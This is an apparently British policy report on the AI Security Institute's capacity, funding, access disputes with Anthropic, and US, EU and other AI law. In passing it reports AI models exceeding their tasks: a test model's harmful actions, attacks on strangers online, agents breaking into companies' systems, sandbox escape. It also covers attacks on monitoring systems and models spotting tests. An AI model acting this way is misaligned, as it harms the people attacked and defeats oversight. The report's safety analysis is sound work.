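On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the BIST Committee, wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland. He asked for the complete report on the company's research by 4 December, or an explanation of each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*).

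On the day of the deadline, Anthropic refused to give the committee either the full report or the missing information. In the company's reply, White (2026) said that the redactions had removed highly sensitive commercial information that could speed up other AI developers. White gave only this general reason and did not address the redactions individually. White also conceded, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

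Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of the public version, but argued that Anthropic could still show it privately to a scrutiny committee. He also said that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition with their peers ahead of public safety. By early December neither side had announced an agreement.

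### Would confidential disclosure work?

Companies have three main reasons to limit what evaluators reveal: trade secrets are valuable, details of weaknesses could help attackers, and research methods could help rivals catch up. The last reason is partly a safety argument. If the redacted evidence would help other developers move faster, publishing it could worsen the race that METR's findings make worrying. It would also reduce Anthropic's lead, so the company's commercial interest and its stated concern for safety support the same redactions. Outsiders can't tell which mattered more without seeing what the company removed.

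These are mostly reasons not to publish. A confidential copy would not help a rival or an attacker unless it leaked, and Anthropic has already accepted this reasoning by showing the evidence to METR. Earlier, in March 2026, METR reviewed the full version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria, including their scope (METR, 2026). Brundage and colleagues point out that companies in many industries routinely show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers. The researchers propose giving unredacted audit reports to company boards and, in some cases, to regulators.

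Each new reader increases the risk of a leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which gave access only to public models, and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Sharing information with a committee of MPs adds another problem, because a company can sue an evaluator who breaks a confidentiality agreement but can't sue an MP over something said in Parliament. Anthropic would have to rely on the committee's own rules and its members' discretion.

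MPs would also struggle to judge the evidence without help. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Byrne's committee could confirm that Anthropic had not hidden an obvious contradiction, but would need technical advisers to check whether METR's conclusion was right.

The AI Security Institute could be a suitable adviser because it already handles secret tests and has the expertise to assess the evidence. Its staff could read the full report at Anthropic's offices, without taking a copy, and tell the committee whether the hidden evidence supports the published findings. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that only some members of an audit team see very sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Reading the report on site would largely meet Anthropic's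 concern about rivals. But the institute depends on Anthropic's goodwill for early access to the company's models, so it might be reluctant to deliver an unwelcome verdict.

Under any of these arrangements, the public would still have to trust someone who had seen the evidence, but that person would no longer have to be an evaluator Anthropic had chosen. Anthropic could also agree to publish the redacted material later, since a research method that would help a rival today may be common knowledge in a year.

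Not every study requires so much secrecy. In METR's exercise with four companies in early 2026, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except what the report explicitly noted. That study concerned the risk that AI agents used inside the companies were misaligned, whereas METR's autumn study concerned how Anthropic develops new models so quickly, which is much closer to what Anthropic's competitors want to know.

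## Can the institute keep pace with the companies?

With its present staff and budget, the AI Security Institute probably can't keep pace with the companies across its whole remit. It has more than 100 technical staff, and until October 2026 the government planned to hold its budget slightly below the 2025 level for the rest of the decade. The length of the hacking tasks that models can finish has been doubling every few months. The institute could still keep up on a few well-chosen questions, and new money from the Treasury should help.

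### How fast the models are improving

The institute tracks models' progress in hacking by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks they can complete. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that this length was doubling roughly every eight months, according to the technology news site DIGIT. In September 2026 Narayan cited tests that the institute had published in May, telling Parliament that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 and that the most recent models were well above that trend.

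If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. Suppose testers spend six months building a set of hacking tasks that are just too hard for the best models when they start. With a five-month doubling time, the best models can complete tasks about 2.3 times as long by the time the set is ready, and eight times as long fifteen months after the testers started.

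The Last Ones, one of the institute's simulated networks, would take a human expert about 20 hours. An equally demanding test would have to take 46 hours six months later and 160 hours, or about four working weeks, after fifteen months.

All of this assumes that the trend holds, and the result is very sensitive to the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Growth in fifteen months |
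|---|---|---|
| Eight months (the December 2025 figure) | 1.7 times | 3.7 times |
| Five months (the September 2026 figure) | 2.3 times | 8 times |
| Two and a half months (hypothetical) | 5.3 times | 64 times |

The five-month figure is also less exact than it looks. It comes from what the AI Security Institute calls its "narrow cyber suite", so it doesn't show how fast models are improving at biology or at deceiving people. For the longest tasks, the institute mostly relies on experts' estimates of how long a person would take. It has also found that raising the limit on how much computing models can use changes how fast the best ones appear to improve, so a different limit might have produced a different doubling time.

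Longer tasks are also more work for the testers. The institute needs 60 hours of expert time to measure how long three experts each take on a 20-hour task. It would need 480 hours for a 160-hour task, and would have to find three experts who could each spare a month.

Open-weight models also limit how long the institute has to build its tests. In July 2026 the institute reported that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. So when a closed model gains a dangerous ability, the public may be able to download a model with the same ability about half a year later. If testers need six months to build a test for that ability, they may finish too late to give a useful warning.

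### When AI speeds up the research

Companies now use their own models to develop the next ones, which could shorten the doubling time further. The best outside evidence is METR's autumn study of Anthropic. *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) summarises the main finding for MPs, which is that the company's progress on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Anthropic broadly agreed.

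A well-specified task has a clear goal and a way to check whether the model has reached it. Hacking challenges fit that description well, unlike running a business or choosing a research topic. METR's finding therefore applies to the kind of ability the institute measures best, but it covers only one company, which redacted much of the evidence.

Anthropic's models are among those the institute tests, so the institute's five-month doubling time probably already reflects some of the acceleration. Combining the two results to conclude that the doubling time has halved would therefore be a mistake. The last row of the table shows what would happen if the pace doubled again. At that rate, a test that took six months to build would be badly out of date before anyone used it.

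The institute can also use AI to speed up its work. In July 2026 it described how its engineers had used frontier models to search its research platform for configuration mistakes, and models could presumably also help write new test tasks. But a company can use its best model internally for months before outsiders see it, so its researchers will usually have better tools than the institute does. Testers also have more reason to be cautious than a product team, because a model that helps write a test might introduce flaws that a similar model could later exploit.

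### What the directors told the prime minister

On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Andy Burnham a four-page letter about the pace of AI. He cited it the next day before the Liaison Committee, made up mainly of the chairs of the Commons select committees.

According to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026), the directors wrote that the doubling time for cyber tasks had fallen from eight months to under five by February, and that the strongest models released since then were improving even faster. They also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. The directors thought this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months" because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models (quoted in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human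 control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times, 2026).

In the letter, the directors said that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". They also said they believed that, on the current course, capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but that they remained highly uncertain about this.

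The judgement is more solid than the forecast. The institute's staff have spent three years attacking companies' safeguards, and by late 2025 they had found a way past the safeguards of every system they had tested. They would probably know of any good evidence that these techniques would work on much stronger models. The forecast depends on how fast AI research speeds up, which METR's researchers found hard to estimate even with access to a company's internal data.

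A research body that warns of falling behind also makes a case for its own budget. But the Treasury had announced extra money for the institute five weeks earlier, and directors seeking more would have had little reason to stress their uncertainty.

The directors' concern dates back at least to the institute's founding paper of 2023, in which the UK government wrote that "our ability to develop powerful systems outpaces our ability to make them safe". Ministers created the institute partly to help close that gap, and three years later its directors warned that the gap could widen.

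Hiring more testers would let the institute examine more models in more depth, but it would not be enough to close the gap. If the available methods of overseeing a highly capable model don't work, a larger team would mostly gather better evidence that they fail. Better methods are needed, and the institute pays outside researchers to try to develop them. AISI says it is mobilising more than £15 million in grants. By February 2026 its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, had raised £27 million with its partners and chosen its first 60 projects.

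Attackers are already using existing models. The National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to Woollacott. The rise is probably too steep to come only from victims looking harder for signs of AI, though that may explain some of it.

### How much money does it have?

The £66 million annual budget given on the institute's website is for the financial year 2025/26. In research spending plans published in October 2025, DSIT (2025), then its parent ministry, allocated it £60 million a year for the following four years, or £240 million in total up to March 2030. According to a footnote, this would "maintain current operations". The plan would have cut the budget by 9% in the first year, and inflation would have reduced its value further each year after that.

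DSIT called its figures a guide and kept the right to move money between programmes and years, but the plan still shows how much priority ministers gave the institute a year ago. It received 0.4% of the £55.4 billion that the ministry set out in detail. The National Measurement System, which maintains the country's standards for quantities such as mass and time, was to get £131 million in 2026/27, more than twice as much as the institute. Measurement standards are valuable and the laboratories behind them are expensive, but the standards change far more slowly than frontier AI.

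The government changed course on 24 October 2026, in an announcement before the Budget. In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million but did not say over how many years. If the money covers the three financial years from April 2027 to March 2030, it adds £40 million a year and brings the annual budget to £100 million. If the institute spends it in two years, its budget doubles to £120 million a year and then falls back to £60 million. A temporary increase would pay for equipment and contractors but would be a poor basis for hiring specialists who want a secure job.

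In return for the money, the Treasury wants the institute to develop technical standards as well as continue testing new systems and doing research. The institute had taken a step towards this on 12 October, when it published its view of the technical practices that AI developers most urgently need. Writing standards could be a very good use of its knowledge, but it would also occupy experienced people who would otherwise be testing models.

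The institute's £120 million is 29% of the £415 million the Treasury listed for AI security. The rest goes to biosecurity and two cyber defence projects. It includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will also get up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will strengthen the country's defences against disease, but it will probably compete with the institute for the few people who understand both biology and AI.

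### Staff and pay

The AI Security Institute has grown quickly for a public body. It reported more than 30 researchers in its technical team in May 2024, and DSIT (2026) reported more than 100 technical staff in its annual report for the year to March 2026. The team seems to have doubled about every thirteen months, though this rate is approximate because both numbers are minimums. The budget DSIT had planned to 2030 would have stopped this growth.

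The institute's technical staff cover at least nine research areas. The institute lists seven as examples, and it also works on biology and chemistry and on crime. An even split would put about eleven people in each area. Some of them also work on questions far from catastrophic risk. In 2026 the institute published research on whether AI systems identify themselves as AI when asked, on flattery by chatbots and on whether models make office workers more productive.

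In a team of eleven, losing two or three people can set the work back by months, particularly if they built the tests. Figures for annual staff turnover are hard to find, but the institute has had three sets of directors in three years, and its chief technology officer has given up her full-time post. Senior departures make it harder to sustain a long research programme, though they don't prove that researchers are leaving too.

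Pay is an obvious reason for staff to leave the institute. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says the institute has been effective at bringing top technical talent into government even though it pays less than the private sector. The paper gives no figures for the gap. AI companies also offer shares, which can be worth more than the salary, and a government body can't match that.

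The institute could afford to narrow the pay gap. Raising the pay of 100 people by £100,000 each would cost £10 million a year, before pensions and payroll taxes. That is a quarter of the extra £40 million a year the institute would have if the Treasury's money lasts three years. The harder problem is probably political, because ministers would have to defend paying a young engineer more than the prime minister.

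The institute can also offer researchers things that companies can't. They work on models from several rival developers, see some secret government information and can publish findings that embarrass a company. But these attractions depend on access, and a researcher who joined to study unreleased models would have had little reason to stay if the September 2026 interruption had become permanent.

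### Computing

A single test run is cheap. It typically cost $429 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to break into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest published cyber range at the time, so ten runs would cost about $4,300. Costs rise when testers measure how well a model performs on many tasks with plenty of computing power.

Testing a model on 200 tasks, with ten attempts at each, takes 2,000 attempts. If the institute limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, as it does for its single-skill hacking tasks, the model uses at most 5 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, that costs up to $25,000. With the limit of 100 million tokens that the institute used for The Last Ones, the maximum cost rises to $1 million per model. Testing 30 models a year that way would cost up to $30 million, a large part of a £60 million budget. The actual cost would be lower because most attempts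 would end well before the limit.

The institute's own research shows that low token limits, though tempting, make evaluations less accurate. With the security company Irregular, it found that evaluators need large token budgets to understand recent models' hacking abilities. The institute later showed that raising the limits changes both a model's measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks the model can solve.

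The institute has therefore looked for ways to get the same information for less money. It released a free tool called optstop, which repeats a test only until the estimate is precise enough. If a model solves a task on all of its first few attempts, for example, dozens more would add little information. The computing saved can go to tasks the model solves only some of the time.

The institute also needs its own or borrowed computers for some of its work. Companies run their closed models on their own machines, but the institute has to supply the hardware to run an open-weight model or train it further. The government has invested in public supercomputers such as Isambard-AI, which opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025. It is hard to establish how much of that capacity the institute can use.

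### Why secure facilities slow testing down

After the accident of July 2026, in which a model under test took harmful actions beyond its task, the institute changed its test environment. Narayan told Parliament in September that the institute was tightening limits on internet access, monitoring tests in real time and strengthening the sandboxes that contain models and agents, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. On 1 October the institute published an update on the changes it had made and the work that remained.

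These are sensible changes, but each of them makes testing slower or more expensive.

Limits on internet access create work because models, like human programmers, constantly look things up and download software. Staff have to predict what a model will need and copy it into the sealed environment. If they leave out a package the task needs, the model may fail for that reason alone, and testers may conclude that it lacks the skill. A model may also find it easier to recognise a heavily sealed environment as a test, which would make its good behaviour there weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

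Real-time monitoring requires a lot of staff. GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours to break into Zero Energy, so forty runs of that length would total about 1,700 hours. If one person can watch five runs at once, watching them all would take about 340 hours, or nine working weeks. Software can do much of the watching, but someone has to be available to respond at any hour, and keeping one post filled day and night takes about five people. After the runs, the institute's researchers also have to read what the agents did. The institute's free tool Transect, released in the autumn, helps them follow an agent's work and find the parts worth a closer look.

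Space inside the facility is also limited. To run forty attempts at once, the institute needs forty isolated copies of a simulated company network. With only one copy and two weeks before a launch, it can fit in seven runs of 42.6 hours each. Some biology questions need a real laboratory with trained staff, which can't be duplicated quickly. The most sensitive work also requires people with security clearance, which takes time to get and rules out some foreign researchers.

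The containment has to keep improving, because a model that is better at attacking networks is also better at getting out of a sealed one. A nuclear laboratory doesn't have this problem, because plutonium doesn't become harder to contain over time. In March 2026 the institute released SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests that measures whether agents can break out of the software containers that hold them.

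The July accident also showed how one failure can take away much of a small organisation's capacity. Companies kept developing models while the institute stopped its work to investigate. The institute could reduce this risk by running several independent facilities, so that a fault in one would not force it to close the others, but that would cost more and need more engineers.

### What would keeping pace take?

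Older British inspectorates give a rough sense of scale. The Office for Nuclear Regulation has roughly 700 staff for about three dozen licensed sites, or around 20 people per site. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency has more than a thousand staff. Both recover much of their cost through fees on the industries they regulate, whereas taxpayers fund the institute.

At 20 people per company, overseeing six frontier developers would take 120 people, which is close to what the institute already has. But a nuclear reactor can run for forty years on much the same design, so its inspectors have time to get to know it, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI released six models between them in September 2026. Medicines change faster than reactors, but a drug company has to run the trials itself and give the regulator the results. The institute designs and runs many of its own tests, which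 takes far more work than checking someone else's.

A better estimate starts from the work involved. The numbers below are illustrative assumptions, chosen to fit what the institute and other evaluators have done so far. One person is assumed to work about 44 weeks, or 1,650 hours, a year.

| Work | Assumption | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | 30 models a year, with 80 person-weeks on each | 55 |
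| Building new tests | A new set every six months in each of eight areas, at 5,000 hours a set | 50 |
| Working inside companies | Six people at each of five companies | 30 |
| Research on oversight and safeguards | Four teams of ten | 40 |
| Secure facilities | Three posts filled day and night, plus engineers | 25 |
| Total | | 200 |

On these assumptions the institute needs about twice its present technical staff. In 2025/26 it spent up to £660,000 per technical employee, including the cost of managers, support staff, computing and grants. At £600,000 each, 200 technical staff would cost £120 million a year. If the Treasury's money lasts three years, it would provide £100 million a year, enough for about 165. The increase would cover roughly two-thirds of the staffing shortfall, and considerably less if the institute raised salaries or the limits on computing.

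The total depends heavily on its assumptions. If the institute built new tests in four areas instead of eight, it would need about 25 fewer people. If longer tasks raised the time for each set of tests to 10,000 hours, it would need about 50 more. The estimate leaves out enforcement because the institute has no rules to enforce. A regulator would also need lawyers and inspectors.

The institute's workload depends more on how many models come out, how many risks it covers and how long it takes to build a test than on the length of the tasks models can complete. It therefore doesn't have to double its staff every five months just because task lengths double. But even with enough money for a team of 200, at its past rate of growth the institute would reach that size in spring 2027 at the earliest, and the new staff would then have to learn the job. By that time, if the five-month trend continued,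 models would be able to complete hacking tasks several times longer than they could in spring 2026.

### Could a small team be enough?

Some people, including Cavanaugh and Camilleri, think the institute should do less and do it better. They call its technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. They want the institute to concentrate on work where it adds something unique, rather than on work such as funding research or leading the use of AI in public services. But the institute already funds research through the Alignment Project.

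A small team of skilled attackers can show that a safeguard fails, because it needs to succeed only once. The institute can also choose research that stays useful after a model is replaced. For example, its Control Red Team attacks the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own agents. A company may replace its best model every few months but keep the same monitoring system, so a weakness found there could matter for several models.

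Companies do most of their own testing, and the institute could check a sample of it. Suppose a company makes several hundred factual claims about a model's safety, and one in ten is wrong. If the institute checks 20 of them at random, it has an 88% chance of finding at least one error. A company that expects such checks has reason to be more careful with all its claims. But if only one claim in a hundred is wrong, the same 20 checks have an 18% chance of finding an error, and an error they miss could be in a claim about biological weapons. The institute should therefore check the claims that matter most every time and sample the rest.

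The institute can also get others to do some of the work. It already gives away its testing software, Inspect. In 2024 it offered outsiders a bounty for writing new tests, and in July 2026 it shared the work of assessing the Chinese model Kimi K3 with its American counterpart, CAISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it also help set requirements for private British testing firms, and that the national accreditation service certify those that meet them. Certified firms could then take over routine tests. But setting this up would take staff time before it saved any, and firms that depend on fees from AI companies may hesitate to upset them.

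They also propose that the institute work with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious, risky research, on problems such as tracing the actions of AI agents. This makes financial sense because ARIA could pay for research on a scale that the institute can't. DSIT planned to raise ARIA's budget from £220 million in 2026/27 to £400 million in 2029/30. The institute would identify the questions worth funding.

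Choosing good questions is hard when models do things that nobody expected. The institute's most important discovery of the summer, that a model would attack strangers on the internet, came from a test of hacking skill that wasn't designed to look for such behaviour. A team focused on a short list of known dangers could still have found this, but it would have run fewer tests and had fewer people reading the results. The institute therefore has to use some of its capacity for exploration, even though this work looks wasteful until it finds something.

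Companies' launches are not evenly spaced, which is also difficult for a small team. On 22 September 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI released three models between them. An organisation with just enough staff for an average month would have to skip some models or rush the testing in a month like that.

Much depends on what ministers want from the institute. At its present size, it can warn them about serious dangers in some of the leading models, as it has done repeatedly. As the tests become longer, it would have to drop some of its other research to do this well, and the studies of office productivity would be a reasonable place to start. If ministers also want every major new model to be thoroughly examined, the institute needs closer to 200 technical staff. Companies would also have to provide each model early enough, because a larger team can't make up for weeks of lost testing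 time.

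## How does the UK compare with the United States, the European Union and others?

The European Commission can fine a company that refuses to let its testers examine a frontier model. The British government can't, and no American law on AI lets the US government do so either, though it can pressure companies based in the United States in other ways. Britain's strength is testing, and the AI Security Institute has published more detailed results than any comparable government body, but its legal powers are closer to Japan's than to the EU's.

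The table shows the position in early December 2026. It covers rules aimed at AI but not general laws, such as those on personal data and fraud. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's rules on AI models.

| Jurisdiction | Law covering frontier models? | Who tests them? | Can officials demand access? | Must companies report incidents? | Can officials stop a release? | Maximum penalty |
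|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | No | AISI, with companies' consent | No | No | No | None |
| US (federal) | No | CAISI and security agencies, with companies' consent | No | The White House expects it, but no statute requires it | No general power, but export controls can restrict access | None specific to AI models |
| California | Yes, since January 2026 | The companies | No | Yes | No | $1 million per violation |
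| New York | Yes, from January 2027 | The companies | No | Yes | No | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU | Yes | The companies, with checks by the AI Office | Yes | Yes, if serious | Yes | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China | Yes, for services offered to the public | The companies, against official standards | Yes | Yes, for cyber incidents | Yes | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |
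| South Korea | Yes | The companies | Yes, in an investigation | They must report on their safety work | Officials can order a company to stop breaking the law | 30 million won (roughly £15,000) |
| Japan | Only a general law promoting AI | The companies and a small institute | No | No | No | None |

### The American testing centre

CAISI does much the same job in the United States as the AI Security Institute does in Britain. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the standards agency NIST, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it in August 2024 to provide major new models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to pre-release reviews, according to Stan. All these agreements are voluntary.

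The centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). By October the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though people still often call it CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would now answer to two White House officials, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross.

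A month later the "tiny" centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some of its work still reaches the public through partners. In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of tests meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described it as the first benchmark from the company's partnership with the centre.

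Critics worry that testers who report to the White House can't be independent of it. The same worry applies in Britain, where the AI Security Institute moved into the prime minister's own department in July. Neither the institute nor its American counterpart has a founding statute to protect it. Congress is closer than Parliament to providing one, since a House committee advanced a bill in June that would write the American centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The main difference for now is that the British institute still makes much of what it finds public.

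### White House review before release

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a separate review of models that are good at hacking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it works. Security agencies build secret tests to measure a model's hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects government systems, decides whether a model has crossed a secret threshold. If it has, the government asks the developer to hand over the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to the first "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

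The order allows at most 30 days for the review. The full 30 days would be more than outside testers usually get; METR had only 10 business days with Claude Mythos 5.1. The review covers hacking, so a model that was dangerous only because of the information it could provide about biological viruses would not qualify.

The US administration finished designing its voluntary AI safety tests in August, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. At the time, a White House official gave no details of what the tests would measure or how the administration would report the results (Rozen, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It suggests bringing in federally funded research centres, which already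 have secure buildings and don't depend on AI companies for money.

The order is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or forbid a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In practice, the government has more influence. It used export controls to cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models in June, and in September a request was enough to keep new models from British testers. A company that expects to need the government's goodwill soon has good reason to comply with such requests. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Hashim describes a proposed licensing system as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does.

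The White House has also collected promises. In September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, with four points centred on internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, saw this as a decision to stick with self-regulation. The original text had no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

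- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The dates are much more specific than anything in the British memoranda. But the companies only have to hire an auditor by the end of the year, and there is no deadline for finishing the audit.

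### California and New York

The American laws that bind frontier developers are state laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

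A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is fairly narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls counts if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is therefore arguable whether the law covered the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which apparently hurt nobody. Legislators probably had larger disasters in mind, since the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

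New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

Both states require companies to state publicly what they will do and punish them if they don't do it, but neither can demand a model for testing or stop a release. These laws give Californians a legal remedy that Britons lack. British officials also benefit, because they can read for free the safety frameworks that Californian law requires companies to publish.

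No federal law overrides these state laws. Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. Congress could override state laws, and one of the main disputes over a federal bill has been whether it should.

### The bills before Congress

In June 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a framework that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, Roll Call, 2026). It would also have written existing federal programmes into law (*Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, Kelley, 2026). Trahan and Obernolte then led the original version of the FRONTIER Act, which Restrepo thought could become the first comprehensive federal framework for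 frontier AI (*The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026).

Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and that two more ambitious proposals appeared in the first week of December, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff and a draft of the SAFE AI Act from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

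Senators had been working on a separate bill. In September, Senate majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). They disagreed about who should run the tests, and Klobuchar insisted that companies would have to work with government experts. The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

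Anthropic wrote its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill then before Congress. Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

| Proposal | Who would test models? | Could the government block a release? | Effect on state laws |
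|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Yes | Keeps stronger ones |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Yes, because each release would need approval | Keeps stronger ones |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Yes, but without binding federal safety standards | Keeps stronger ones |
| Senate draft (September) | In dispute | Yes, subject to challenge in federal court | Overrides them |
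| Anthropic's draft (October) | Evaluators, who would need no licence | Only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. It would require models to be tested before companies use them internally as well as before release, and would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to others. It would also let officials limit how fast a company increases its models' abilities and require a set level of human oversight of AI research. Hashim thinks this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research.

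But most of these measures would take effect 18 months after the Act passed. Only the emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete kept doubling every five months, it would grow about twelvefold in those 18 months.

None of these proposals is law, and any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three December proposals with a Republican backer. For now, Congress is seriously debating a frontier AI law, while the British government has rejected one.

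### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU already has such a law, the AI Act. It imposes basic duties on anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, such as keeping technical documents and having a copyright policy. It adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold as having systemic risk.

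A rough rule for estimating the computing used to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, so the model would face the EU's heavier duties but not California's.

A company with a systemic-risk model must do four things under Article 55 of the Act:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
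- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack and theft.

The Act gives little detail, so the Commission had experts draw up a voluntary code of practice, which it published in July 2025. Signing it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act, which they must otherwise show by other means. Most leading American developers signed at least the part on safety, although Meta refused. The code sets deadlines for first reports of incidents, such as two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cyber security breach. Under the code, companies should also generally have outside evaluators test a systemic-risk model, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe.

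These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect on 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, lists these powers. Article 91 lets the AI Office demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and request access to do so, including access through an API or to source code. Article 93 lets it order a company to fix a problem, restrict a model's availability or withdraw the model from the market. Article 101 covers fines. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, a 3% fine would be €600 million, several hundred times the maximum for one violation in California.

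The AI Office can evaluate a model only when the documents it has received aren't enough to judge whether the company is complying, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Act doesn't require companies to wait for the Commission's approval before releasing a model, although *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes evaluations before release. A developer can therefore launch a model in Europe when it chooses and dispute any objections from the AI Office afterwards. Companies also have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance, though few of those are still at the frontier.

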